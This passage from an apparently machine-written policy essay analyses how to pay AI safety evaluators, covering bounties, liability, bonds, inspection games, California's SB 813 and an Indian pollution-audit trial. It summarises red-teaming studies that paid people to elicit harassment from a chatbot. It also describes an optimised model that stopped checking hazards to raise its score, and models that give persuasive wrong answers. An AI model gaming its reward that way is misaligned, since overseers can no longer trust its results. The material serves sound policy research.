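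*Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, an April 2024 policy brief by Rehse, Valet and Walter, contains the most developed proposal for AI. It covers how to carry out the testing that the EU's AI Act requires. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to make it misbehave. Rehse, Valet and Walter would pay red-teamers more for flaws that are more harmful and for flaws that differ from those already found. Paying more for different flaws should stop testers from submitting variations on one trick. Separate validators would decide whether an output was unwanted and how serious it was, and an independent organiser would recruit both the red-teamers and the validators.

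The developer would pay for all of this, and Rehse and colleagues argue that this would also improve its own work, because it would owe less in rewards for a model with fewer flaws. In this respect rewards per flaw are better than profit shares, since the developer loses money when the evaluator finds a flaw and can reduce the loss by testing and repairing the model earlier.

But the developer can also reduce the loss by choosing weak testers, restricting their access or disputing what they find. The independent organiser and validators are supposed to prevent this, and the brief suggests that governments might make such testing mandatory. If a public body paid the reward instead, the developer would have less reason to obstruct the testers, but it would also lose its reason to find the flaws first. A reward per flaw also doesn't make the developer fix a flaw after paying for it.

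An evaluator also earns no reward for a thorough search that finds nothing, even though that result may be what the developer and the public most need to know. If each week of searching has a one in ten chance of success, an evaluator that spends $500,000 on a ten-week search has a 35% chance of finding nothing. Few nonprofits could take that risk repeatedly. Those that could might concentrate on models they expected to be easy to break and neglect the ones whose safety was most uncertain.

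The strongest version of the proposal probably combines a fee with a reward. The fee can pay for the evaluator's time, so a week without findings no longer threatens the evaluator's survival, and the reward only has to make careful work worthwhile. If careful work costs an extra $5,000 of effort in a week and raises the chance of finding a serious flaw from 5% to 10%, a reward of $100,000 is enough.

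### Students who shared revenue

In *Productivity Under Group Incentives* (1997), Nalbantian and Schotter tested revenue sharing and several alternatives on 408 students at New York University. In the sharing experiments, anonymous groups of six chose numbers from 0 to 100 that stood for effort. Higher numbers cost the student more but raised the group's revenue, which the six divided equally. A random amount also raised or lowered output, and students saw only the group's total. The six would have earned the most on average, after costs, if each had chosen 75, but a student who cared only about their own earnings should have chosen 12.5, whatever the others did.

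When groups began with revenue sharing, students chose an average effort of 34.86 in the first round and 18.63 in the twenty-fifth. They were more generous than the theory predicts, but much of the generosity wore off. Groups that switched to revenue sharing from a different scheme also soon slacked, regardless of how well they had worked before.

Setting a group target did not solve the problem. In one scheme, students shared all the revenue if the group reached the efficient output and received almost nothing otherwise. Full effort was an equilibrium, but a student who worked hard could lose nearly all their pay because of bad luck or one lazy colleague. Effort typically collapsed after the group had missed the target enough times. Paying a developer and evaluator only if their model meets a demanding safety threshold could fail in the same way.

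Nalbantian and Schotter found that competition between groups produced more effort than any of the targets. They set two groups of six against each other and moved a fixed sum from the group with lower output to the one with higher output. A developer could similarly have two evaluators search the same model for problems and pay a prize to the one that found more. The economists warn, however, that competition can undermine cooperation where groups depend on one another. This may apply to evaluators, who currently benefit from sharing methods.

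The experiment also included individual monitoring, in which the students lost most of their pay if an inspection caught them slacking. With a 70% chance of inspection, the median student made the efficient effort. With a 30% chance, students who had previously faced the higher rate made almost no effort. Only 30 students took part in this comparison.

The study is good evidence that effort declines when people repeatedly share one result, but the size of the decline probably doesn't apply to evaluators. With two people in the same game instead of six, predicted effort would be 37.5, half the efficient level. The students also couldn't talk, had no reputations to protect and had no reason except money to care about the output.

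### Red-teamers paid for novelty

Rehse and his colleagues later tested part of their own proposal in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025). They recruited 521 people online for one experiment and 554 for another, and asked them to make a small chatbot, Mistral-7B-Instruct, produce harassing messages. An automated system scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1, and also scored how much its meaning differed from that of earlier replies.

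The control group's bonus depended only on the harassment score. For the other group, the researchers multiplied that score by a novelty score. In the first experiment, novelty ranged from 0 to 1, so this group earned no more than the control group for equally harassing replies. In the second, it ranged from 1 to 2, so they earned at least as much. Running both versions helps separate the effect of rewarding novelty from the effect of paying more or less.

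The researchers expected the novelty reward to raise the average score on the main measure, harassment multiplied by novelty, but the control group scored higher in both experiments (p = 0.025 and p = 0.037). Those p-values come from one-sided tests in the direction opposite to the prediction, and two-sided tests would roughly double them, so the evidence that the reward did harm is modest. Participants who had to pursue novelty were worse at eliciting harassment, and many of their replies scored close to zero. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they wrote, so the participants pursuing novelty seem to have found the task harder rather than tried less.

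The results look better for the proposal among replies that passed a minimum level of harassment, where the novelty group's were consistently more novel. Rehse and colleagues suggest combining novelty rewards with a minimum standard of harm, and stress that payment cannot replace skill.

This experiment is the closest of the three to real evaluation, but it lacks the most important comparison, a group paid a flat fee. Both groups earned more for more harmful outputs, so the results can't show whether paying for flaws makes people search harder. The participants were members of the public who attacked a weak model for about half an hour, and the paper is an unfinished draft with several tables missing. The experiment does show that a sensible-looking reward formula can lower the output it was meant to raise. A developer who wanted to pay professional evaluators this way should probably test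 the formula first.

### AI agents and the size of their stake

The experiments on language models described earlier varied an agent's share of a team reward directly, which neither of the human studies did. Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models, at nine prices for revealing the hazard to the other agent. Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, never paid in 405 decisions where its share was just too small to make paying worthwhile, and paid in 404 of 405 where its share was just large enough. A slightly larger share can therefore determine whether an agent like this pays. Claude Opus 4.8 also responded to its share but paid in 46.3% of the cases where doing so left it worse off, so a larger share would increase its effort less.

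Another part of the study shows a danger in rewarding results. Malenfant used an automated procedure that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to improve its score in the full game. The success rate of Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, rose from 22.2% of episodes to 100%, but the rate at which it paid to uncover hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training episodes the most attractive option was always the dangerous one, so the new instructions were to avoid that option without checking.

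When Malenfant removed this pattern, the optimised version succeeded in 12.5% of episodes, and when he reversed it, in none. The original version, which still checked, succeeded in 89.1% of episodes in the first test and 100% in the second. An evaluator paid by results could make a similar mistake by repeating the attacks that broke last year's models. It would look very productive until developers fixed those weaknesses.

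The analogy is loose, because Malenfant deliberately built the pattern into the game and optimised instructions rather than paying anyone. His remedy was to replay each episode with and without the check, vary the hidden danger while keeping everything visible the same, and give credit only when checking improved the result in every version. The resulting instructions kept the models checking even after the pattern changed. This remedy is also hard to copy in a contract, because a developer and an evaluator can't replay a release to see what would have happened if one of them had worked harder.

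## The case for penalties, liability and outside money

If a developer and an evaluator divide only what they produce, they cannot both receive the full value of their own work. An outside party, called a budget breaker, can remove that limit. In AI safety, this could be a government, an insurer or a court that awards damages.

### Paying both parties the whole result

In the running example, Y = 8d + 4e, and effort costs the developer d²/2 and the evaluator e²/2. Suppose an outsider takes Y, pays each party an amount equal to Y, and charges them fixed fees that total 80. Each party receives the full value of its own effort, so both choose the first-best levels, d = 8 and e = 4, and Y is 80.

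The outsider receives 80 from the joint result and 80 in fees, and pays out 160, so it breaks even. The fees affect only how the two parties divide the gains. If the developer pays 30 and the evaluator 50, the developer keeps 18 after the cost of its effort and the evaluator keeps 22. They would earn the same under the simple contract if a court could verify their efforts, but this arrangement doesn't require anyone to monitor them.

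This scheme is also more robust than the contract that pays both parties only if Y reaches 80. Each party's best choice is the same whatever the other does, so they can't get stuck doing nothing. As long as the parties don't mind risk, luck doesn't weaken their incentives either, because it changes what they earn but not what they gain from an extra unit of effort.

### An outsider who profits from failure

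The outsider's net gain is Y + 80 − 2Y, or 80 − Y, which is zero if both parties do their jobs and positive if they don't. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that an outsider in this position has a moral hazard problem of its own.

The outsider could secretly bribe the developer to cut its effort from 8 to 7. The developer's pay would fall by 8 and its costs by 7.5, so it would lose only 0.5, while the outsider would gain 8. A bribe of 1 would therefore leave both better off. Together they would gain most if the developer did no safety work. Y would then be 16, and the outsider could compensate the developer for its loss of 32 and still have 32 left. The evaluator would be 64 worse off, even though it did everything it promised.

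The original objection was to a contract that gives the outsider everything if output falls short. 鵜野 (2024) explains it step by step in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of this literature. In the example, the contract would pay the developer 50 and the evaluator 30 if Y reached 80, and nothing otherwise. The outsider could offer the evaluator 31 to search slightly less carefully. If Y then came to 79, the outsider would keep 48, and the developer would receive nothing for effort that cost it 32. Hiring a second outsider to watch the first doesn't help, because the second could join a secret deal too. Eswaran and Kotwal think this may explain why firms spend so much on supervision when a budget-breaking contract looks cheaper.

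This worry has come up in practice. In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont tied some of the pay in its fibres division to profit, with no bonus if profit fell below 80% of a target. According to 鵜野, a union representative said many workers feared management would write down assets and wipe out the year's profit. He asked how the workers could check whether they had reached the target.

In *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, Gaynor (1989) designed a payment scheme that gives the outsider no reason to cheat. As 鵜野 explains the argument, the parties can see the result and dismiss the outsider afterwards. If luck plays no part, a result below 80 proves that somebody cheated, so an outsider who values the job will not cheat. The argument is less reassuring for AI safety, where a bad outcome might have an innocent explanation.

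A government seems unlikely to bribe an evaluator to miss a flaw, since the officials couldn't keep the forfeited fees and would have to answer for the accident. A private fund that kept the fees would be more worrying. It could do harm without bribing anyone, by neglecting to pass on a warning.

### Making each party pay for the whole harm

Legal liability can serve the same purpose as a budget breaker, with penalties instead of payments. Suppose a model would cause expected harm of 100 without safety work, and effort reduces that harm to 100 − Y. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm whether or not it was careless.

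If a court splits the damages equally, it recreates the team problem. The developer chooses d = 4 and the evaluator chooses e = 2, as they do when they split Y equally, and the expected harm is 60. If the court instead charges each party for the whole harm, they choose d = 8 and e = 4, and the expected harm falls to 20.

The two parties then pay an expected 40 for harm of 20. If the victims received all of it, they would profit from accidents, much like Eswaran and Kotwal's outsider. The state could keep the second 20, but the developer would then rather work alone, even though hiring the evaluator would prevent harm of 16 at a cost of 8. The evaluator expects to spend 8 on effort and 20 on damages, so it will ask for a fee of at least 28. The developer's own effort and damages cost it 52, which brings its total to 80. Without an evaluator, it would choose d = 8, face expected damages of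 36 and spend only 68 in total.

The law could solve this by requiring outside evaluation. The state could also pay evaluators a fixed subsidy of 20, equal to the extra damages it expects to collect. The developer's total would then fall to 60. The subsidy wouldn't reduce the evaluator's effort because it doesn't depend on what the evaluator does.

Another option is to make only one party liable. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes this for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers of frontier models would bear strict and exclusive liability up to a limit, as nuclear power operators do. If we ignore the limit, exclusive liability gives d = 8 and e = 0 in the example, for a net value of 32, compared with 30 from an equal split and 33.6 from the best split. Exclusive liability therefore loses little value when the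 developer's work matters most, but something other than fear of lawsuits has to motivate the evaluator.

### Negligence, if a court can judge it

A negligence rule makes a party pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law sets the standards at d = 8 and e = 4 and charges the whole harm to a party that alone falls short. If the evaluator meets its standard, a developer that also complies spends 32 on effort and pays no damages. Falling even slightly short would raise the developer's total cost to more than 52. The evaluator's total cost would similarly rise from 8 to more than 28. Both therefore comply, and no outsider has to add or remove money. The victims bear the remaining harm of 20.

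A negligence rule escapes Holmström's theorem only if the court can see *d* and *e*, in which case a contract could have specified them. The quality of a search is as hard to judge in a negligence case as in a contract dispute, and an accident makes it harder still because the missed flaw then looks obvious. A negligence rule may therefore get evaluators to do whatever a court can count without changing the rest of their work.

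Courts will probably have to rule on AI developers' liability anyway. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tort law, which lets people sue for harm, almost certainly already applies to frontier developers for at least some harms. The paper calls tort law America's default way of governing these developers and notes that the most prominent proposed AI laws have relied on negligence. It also reports the objection that tort law works as a lottery, in which companies pay because a victim is sympathetic rather than because they were at fault. If that objection is right, liability would still cost companies money but would do little to reward care.

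### Evaluators who cannot pay

Evaluators also have to be able to pay the penalties. In the earlier example of a rare disaster, an evaluator motivated only by money needed at least $5 million at stake before it would spend $50,000 on a careful search that lowers the risk from 2% to 1%. If it owns only $2 million, that is the most it can lose, whether a court awards damages of $10 million or $10 billion. The search then reduces its expected loss by only $20,000, so it won't do the search.

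This is limited liability, which lawyers also call the judgment-proof problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper about AI products that give legal help, applies the legal economist Steven Shavell's version of the argument to young companies with little money. It adds that providers often limit by contract what they might owe. Large developers have much more money than evaluators, but Trout argues that a catastrophe could cost more than they could pay too.

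Sometimes the law itself limits liability. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which tests whether language models apply the right version of a statute, includes an example from German accounting law. An auditor carelessly approves false accounts in March 2020, and the client loses €1.2 million. The law in force at the time capped the auditor's liability for negligence at €1 million per audit, so the client can't recover the remaining €200,000.

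*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) observes that even a careful audit can reach the wrong conclusion, for instance by approving the AI system of a self-driving car that later causes an accident. If the legal burden is too heavy, very few people will be willing to do audits, so the report suggests considering exemptions or insurance for auditors. Small nonprofits are especially likely to stop auditing. A penalty large enough to motivate an evaluator may therefore also put it out of business.

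#### What insurance changes

Insurance makes more money available to victims, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose the evaluator above buys insurance for $100 million of damages. With a 2% chance of disaster, the insurer expects to pay $2 million, and a careful search would reduce this to $1 million. If the insurer can tell that the evaluator searched carefully, it can lower the premium by up to $1 million, far more than the $50,000 the search costs. If it can't tell, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the evaluator saves money by skipping the search. A $5 million deductible would restore the incentive, but the evaluator doesn't have that much money.

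Insurance therefore helps if insurers are better than courts at judging effort. That seems plausible, since an insurer can inspect work before an accident and refuse cover to an organisation it doesn't trust. Trout recommends making insurance mandatory for developers. Drawing on the example of nuclear power, he expects insurers to model risks, monitor their clients, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation.

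Insurers would need evidence to do this, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits could supply standardised data for insuring developers. Audits help less when the insurer's client is the evaluator, because the insurer can't tell from a report whether the people who wrote it searched carefully.

It is also unclear how much ordinary insurance covers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks separately. Evaluators and developers are least able to pay for catastrophic losses.

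#### What a bond changes

A forfeitable bond is money that the evaluator deposits in advance and loses if it missed a serious flaw. This solves one problem with penalties, that the evaluator might spend the money or go bankrupt before paying, but the evaluator can still only deposit money it has. 鵜野 notes this limit for a more ambitious version, in which every member of a team deposits the full value of the efficient output in advance.

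How large the bond must be depends on what triggers its loss. To encourage careful work, the bond must be large enough that such work reduces the evaluator's expected loss by more than the work costs. If only a disaster triggers the loss, the evaluator above would need to deposit $5 million. Suppose instead that the evaluator loses the bond when a second team repeats part of the evaluation and finds the search careless. If that team would catch half of all careless searches and wrongly fault one careful search in ten, careful work lowers the chance of losing the bond by 40 percentage points, so $125,000 is enough. A small evaluator might be able to deposit that much, or a foundation could provide it and would then have its own reason to watch how the evaluator works.

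Neither the developer nor the second team should receive the forfeited money, since either could then profit from a false accusation. The bond also requires regular checks, and someone needs a reason to carry them out.

### Why a larger fine may not reduce shirking

Suppose a developer can shirk on a repair and save 10. An evaluator can check the repair at a cost of 2. If the evaluator catches the developer shirking, it earns 20 and the developer pays a fine of 50. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Economists call this an inspection game.

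Neither party can settle on one choice. If the evaluator always checked, the developer would never shirk, and the evaluator would be paying for checks that found nothing. If it then stopped checking, the developer would start shirking. In equilibrium, each party randomizes so that the other is indifferent between its two choices. The evaluator is indifferent when 20 times the chance of shirking equals 2, so the developer shirks 10% of the time. The developer is indifferent when 50 times the chance of a check equals 10, so the evaluator checks 20% of the time.

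If the fine rises to 100, a 10% chance of a check is enough to make the developer indifferent, so the evaluator checks half as often. The developer still shirks 10% of the time, because the evaluator's costs and rewards haven't changed. The larger fine saves money on checks, but the share of all repairs with undetected shirking rises from 8% to 9%.

| Change to the game | Developer shirks | Evaluator checks | Undetected shirking |
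|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine of 50) | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Raise the fine to 100 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Raise the evaluator's reward to 40 | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Charge the evaluator 5 for checking a diligent developer | 28% | 20% | 22.4% |

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula that gives all these results. Its players are AI models rather than companies. One answers questions and may be tempted to give a persuasive but wrong answer, and the other decides whether to audit it. The last row of the table comes from the formula's term for false alarms. False alarms may matter in practice because an evaluator that repeatedly questions good work could lose the developer's goodwill, and a modest loss of goodwill nearly triples the rate of shirking.

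These percentages describe an equilibrium that real players may never reach. Agarwal and colleagues find that the equilibrium isn't generally stable when the players learn gradually, so the researchers adjust the rewards as the models' behaviour changes. In programming tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, these adjustments reduced hallucinations by 52% relative to their best alternatives. A regulator could also adjust its fines and rewards, but it would have far fewer rounds to learn from.

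The result also depends on the evaluator choosing how often to check. If a law required checks on 25% of repairs, a fine of 50 would end the shirking, and a fine of 100 would do so with checks on just over 10%. In Nalbantian and Schotter's experiment, the researchers likewise fixed the students' chance of being inspected. For AI evaluators, a law can fix the number of checks more easily than their quality, so a larger fine might still lead to many superficial checks.

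### Bounty pay and vigilant pay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that rewarding evaluators for catching unsafe developers can fail completely. They model a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet those targets. These regulators resemble evaluators, but they can also slow down a company they catch being unsafe.

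A regulator chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. Investing costs 1 and gives it a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company. A regulator that doesn't invest never detects one. Companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop safely as they race each other to market. In the main illustration, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast and has a 60% chance of disaster. If the regulator catches it, its speed falls to half that of a safe company.

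A flat payment gives regulators no reason to invest if the government can't tell good ones from bad ones. Under bounty pay, the government pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. Under vigilant pay, it always pays, but takes the money back if an unsafe company got past the regulator. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator can expect to earn the following:

| What the companies do | Bounty, invests | Bounty, does not invest | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, does not invest |
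|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only if the regulator invested | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The third row matters most. If companies behave well whenever they face a good regulator, that regulator never catches anyone, so it never earns a bounty and loses its investment however large the bounty is. Vigilant pay rewards it for deterring the companies, while a regulator that didn't invest must return its payment.

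In general, the vigilant payment *g* must satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²),

where r_l − r_h is the extra profit from not investing and p_l is the chance that a regulator that hasn't invested detects an unsafe company. The square appears because two companies race each other, and the formula treats the regulator as keeping its payment only if it catches both. In the example, p_l is zero and the extra profit is 1, so any payment above 1 is enough. If p_l were 0.3, the payment would have to exceed about 1.1.

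Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied whichever strategies were more profitable. They focused on cases where companies prefer to take risks but society would be better off if they didn't. With bounty pay, regulators stopped investing, and companies behaved as they would have with no regulation. Vigilant pay led many regulators to invest and made companies safer. But some companies came to develop safely whatever the regulator did, so regulators could stop investing and still collect 1.2, as the first row shows. Unsafe development could then return.

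Stronger regulation wasn't always better in the model. When risks were low and skipping safety work saved a lot of time, society gained from letting companies skip it, but very generous payments led regulators to slow them down anyway. A government regulator with the same detection rate eliminated harmful risk-taking but also stopped much more of the worthwhile risk-taking. These results depend heavily on how dangerous the AI models are. When the simulation included harm to the public equal to 20% of the benefits of getting the technology sooner, overregulation became a much smaller concern.

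#### What companies can see, and who finds the misses

Companies in this model see how much the regulator invested before they act, but a developer usually can't tell how carefully an evaluator will search. This is why bounties fail in the model but partly work in the inspection game, where the evaluator's reward of 20 is also a bounty. A developer that doesn't know whether anyone is checking sometimes shirks, so the evaluator sometimes has shirking to catch.

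In the inspection game, vigilant pay wouldn't reduce shirking. Suppose the evaluator received 20 unless it missed a case of shirking. A check would cost 2 and would protect the 20 only when the developer had shirked, so the developer would still shirk 10% of the time. The evaluator would earn an average of 18 instead of zero, which might keep it in business. The deterrent advantage of vigilant pay therefore applies mainly to investments that developers can see, such as an evaluator's staff and equipment, and less to how thoroughly the staff read the transcripts.

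Vigilant pay also requires someone to discover the misses later. The simulation assumes that the government always does. If it discovered only one in ten, a regulator that didn't invest would keep its payment 90% of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 10 instead of 1 to make investing worthwhile. Bova and colleagues accept that their proposal needs a government that understands the latest systems and can monitor companies independently. Accidents would probably reveal too few misses, so the government would have to repeat some evaluations or plant flaws for regulators to find.

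In other respects, vigilant pay is quite practical. A regulator can lose only its payment, so the scheme avoids some of the problems of limited liability. Unlike a bounty, it also gives regulators no reason to invent or exaggerate flaws. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives the highest ratings to whoever finds the most problems. But few organisations would want to run a business that one missed flaw could ruin.

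The model leaves out collusion between companies and regulators. Being first to market may be worth so much that a company could outbid any payment the government offers regulators. Bova and colleagues expect that a market with many private regulators would be harder to corrupt than a single one, but they don't test this.

### What California's SB 813 does

California has passed a law on private verifiers, though it includes few of these incentives. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

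The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. Developers don't have to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit.

The agency must consider whether an applicant is independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but it may not agree to any payment that depends on the results of its assessment. This appears to rule out a bonus for a clean report and a bounty for each flaw. Vigilant pay is harder to classify because it depends on whether a report later proves wrong, which the law doesn't address.

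The main penalty for a verifier is the loss of its designation. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take into account failures to follow standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence. A verifier that loses its designation loses the profit it expected to earn from it, which may be small at first because nobody has to hire a verifier. The law doesn't address a verifier's own liability for a careless assessment, and it doesn't require verifiers to carry insurance or post a bond.

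It also does little to change developers' liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier versions would have protected developers much more. The law firm Pillsbury described the original bill as a "certification shield" that gave certified developers a defence against certain claims. One version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

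That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose a lenient certifier. It could also have weakened their own efforts. In the earlier example, a developer liable for the whole harm chooses d = 8, while one whose certificate halves its expected damages chooses only d = 4. The enacted version avoids most of this danger, but it gives developers less reason to bring in a verifier.

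## The case for pay that does not depend on findings

California's SB 813 bars verifiers from accepting any payment that depends on the results of an assessment. The argument for such a rule is that an evaluator sells a truthful report, and a stake in the developer's success gives it a reason to soften that report. Readers usually can't tell a softened report from an honest one.

Flat pay works well here because honesty, unlike effort, requires little sacrifice. An evaluator that has already found a flaw keeps its full fee if it reports the flaw, so even a slight preference for telling the truth is enough reason to do so. A flat fee also avoids rewarding silence, as profit shares can, or exaggeration, as bounties can.

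Credit ratings offer some evidence that financial stakes affect evaluators' judgments. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also cites psychological work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial, so leniency need not be deliberate.

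A flat fee removes an evaluator's financial stake in its findings only if its future income doesn't depend on them either. Suppose an evaluator earns $100,000 above its costs on each job, and a harsh report would lower its chance of getting the next job from 90% to 50%. The harsh report would then reduce its expected profit from that job by $40,000, which has the same effect as a bonus for a clean report, even though the contract includes none. Who chooses the evaluator can therefore matter as much as how the fee is calculated.

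### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated 18 September 2026 from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, concerns evaluators who work inside a developer with employee-like access. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They want organisations that supply such evaluators to meet at least three conditions: no frontier developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and they accept no payment or other reward that depends on what they find.

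The condition about other business may be the most important for large firms. A consultancy might earn $2 million for evaluating a developer's models and $50 million for helping clients install them. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the installation work by 5 percentage points, the expected loss would be $2.5 million, more than the whole evaluation fee. A flat fee would do little to remove the incentive to soften the report.

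The ban on contingent rewards covers a bonus for a clean report and apparently a bounty for each flaw. It might also cover a bonus for accuracy, since a finding's accuracy depends on what the finding was. That would be a pity, because an accuracy bonus favours neither good nor bad news.

These conditions still allow a developer to choose its own evaluator and pay the flat fee itself, so the evaluator could still have a hidden financial incentive to be lenient. The signatories partly address this by asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can count on even after unflattering findings, but they don't specify where that funding should come from.

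Other safeguards address the relationships that evaluators form with developers over time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors, and having them disclose financial and personal ties. Nuclear regulation, banking supervision and financial auditing have similar rules. But rotation requires new people to learn each developer's systems, and waiting periods make it harder to recruit. Because few people have the relevant expertise, Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to a developer, and they expect to rely heavily on disclosure.

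### Cash instead of equity

The same reasoning applies to a developer's own staff. AI companies commonly pay employees, including those who judge whether a model is safe to release, partly in shares. If a warning delays a launch, the shares will probably fall. A risk evaluator who holds $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 from a 5% fall. If the company had paid the same amount in cash, the warning would cost that person nothing directly.

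This reform looks affordable because it need not cover everyone. If a company gave 50 risk evaluators $500,000 each in shares every year, paying them in cash instead would cost $25 million a year, and the company would keep the shares. Deciding who counts as a risk evaluator is harder. Senior executives often make the final decision about a release, and they tend to hold far more shares than the people who run the tests.

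The best objection to pay that does not depend on findings is that owning shares makes an employee's warning more convincing. Colleagues may take a warning more seriously when the person giving it stands to lose money, and they may trust someone with the same pay as everyone else more than an outsider on special terms. This could matter at a company that responds to personalities rather than evidence. But the warning is convincing only because the shares discourage people from giving it. An employee with strong evidence of a disaster might accept a loss of $100,000, while one with a worrying but ambiguous result might keep quiet. A company would want to hear from both.

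Paying evaluators only with a huge prize once events prove a warning right would exclude capable people who need a salary. Those who stayed would need other income, which could create new conflicts of interest. Pay that doesn't depend on findings avoids these problems, although it doesn't protect an employee's promotion prospects or friendships at work.

### Why a flat fee may buy little effort

An obvious objection from economic theory is that an evaluator paid a flat fee, with nothing else at stake, does no work in the running example, where Y = 8d + 4e.

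A flat fee loses more value when the evaluator is more productive. In that example, the net value was 32 with no share for the evaluator and 33.6 under the best split, so a flat fee loses little. If the evaluator were as productive as the developer, so that Y = 8d + 8e, the best split would produce a net value of 48, while a flat fee would still produce only 32.

One reply is that many evaluators care about safety for its own sake. In the example where Y = 8d + 4e, suppose the evaluator cares enough about the result to act as if it received half of Y. It will then choose e = 2 on a flat fee. Because the fee is flat, the developer can keep all of Y and choose d = 8. Y is then 72 and costs are 34, for a net value of 38. No division of the money does as well, because the evaluator's concern for safety adds to its incentives without reducing the developer's.

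This is probably the best theoretical argument for pairing flat pay with a nonprofit evaluator. It assumes that the developer receives the whole benefit of safety, which is generous. It also assumes that the evaluator's concern is real. That is about as hard to verify as effort, and any organisation that wants the work will claim to be dedicated.

Another common argument is that reputation and the prospect of repeat work give evaluators reason to be accurate, but a developer can drop an evaluator for finding too much as well as for careless work. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that pollution auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even though most plants seemed to want leniency. Some developers surely want accurate evaluations too, since a flaw found after release can be very expensive, but they may want accuracy much more in a private report than in a public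 one.

The remaining reply is to re-check some of the work and pay evaluators enough that they want to keep getting it. Suppose an evaluator earns $100,000 above its costs on each job and expects five more jobs, worth $500,000 in total. It could save $40,000 on the current job by searching carelessly. If a second team re-checks 20% of evaluations and detects half of the careless ones, a careless evaluator has a 10% chance of losing that future work, for an expected loss of $50,000. That exceeds the $40,000 saving, so the evaluator does better to search carefully even though its fee is fixed. Economists call pay set high enough to have this effect an efficiency wage.

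Evaluators need both a fee above their costs and a real chance of being checked. An evaluator whose fee only just covers its costs has little to lose, and one that nobody checks can keep the extra money even if its work is poor. Duflo and colleagues mention a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Embedding several organisations in the same developer and letting them disclose their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum also wants, could serve as a rough re-check.

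### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an annual environmental audit to the state regulator, and each plant has hired and paid its own auditor. The system already had some of the safeguards that people now suggest for AI. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed false reports.

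Those safeguards did not work well. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then about $800, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Before the study, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said that the reports were unreliable.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors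 knew there would be re-checks but not when.

In the second year, the researchers added a reward for accuracy while keeping average pay at 45,000 rupees per audit. They compared each auditor's readings with the re-checks and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

#### What happened to the reports

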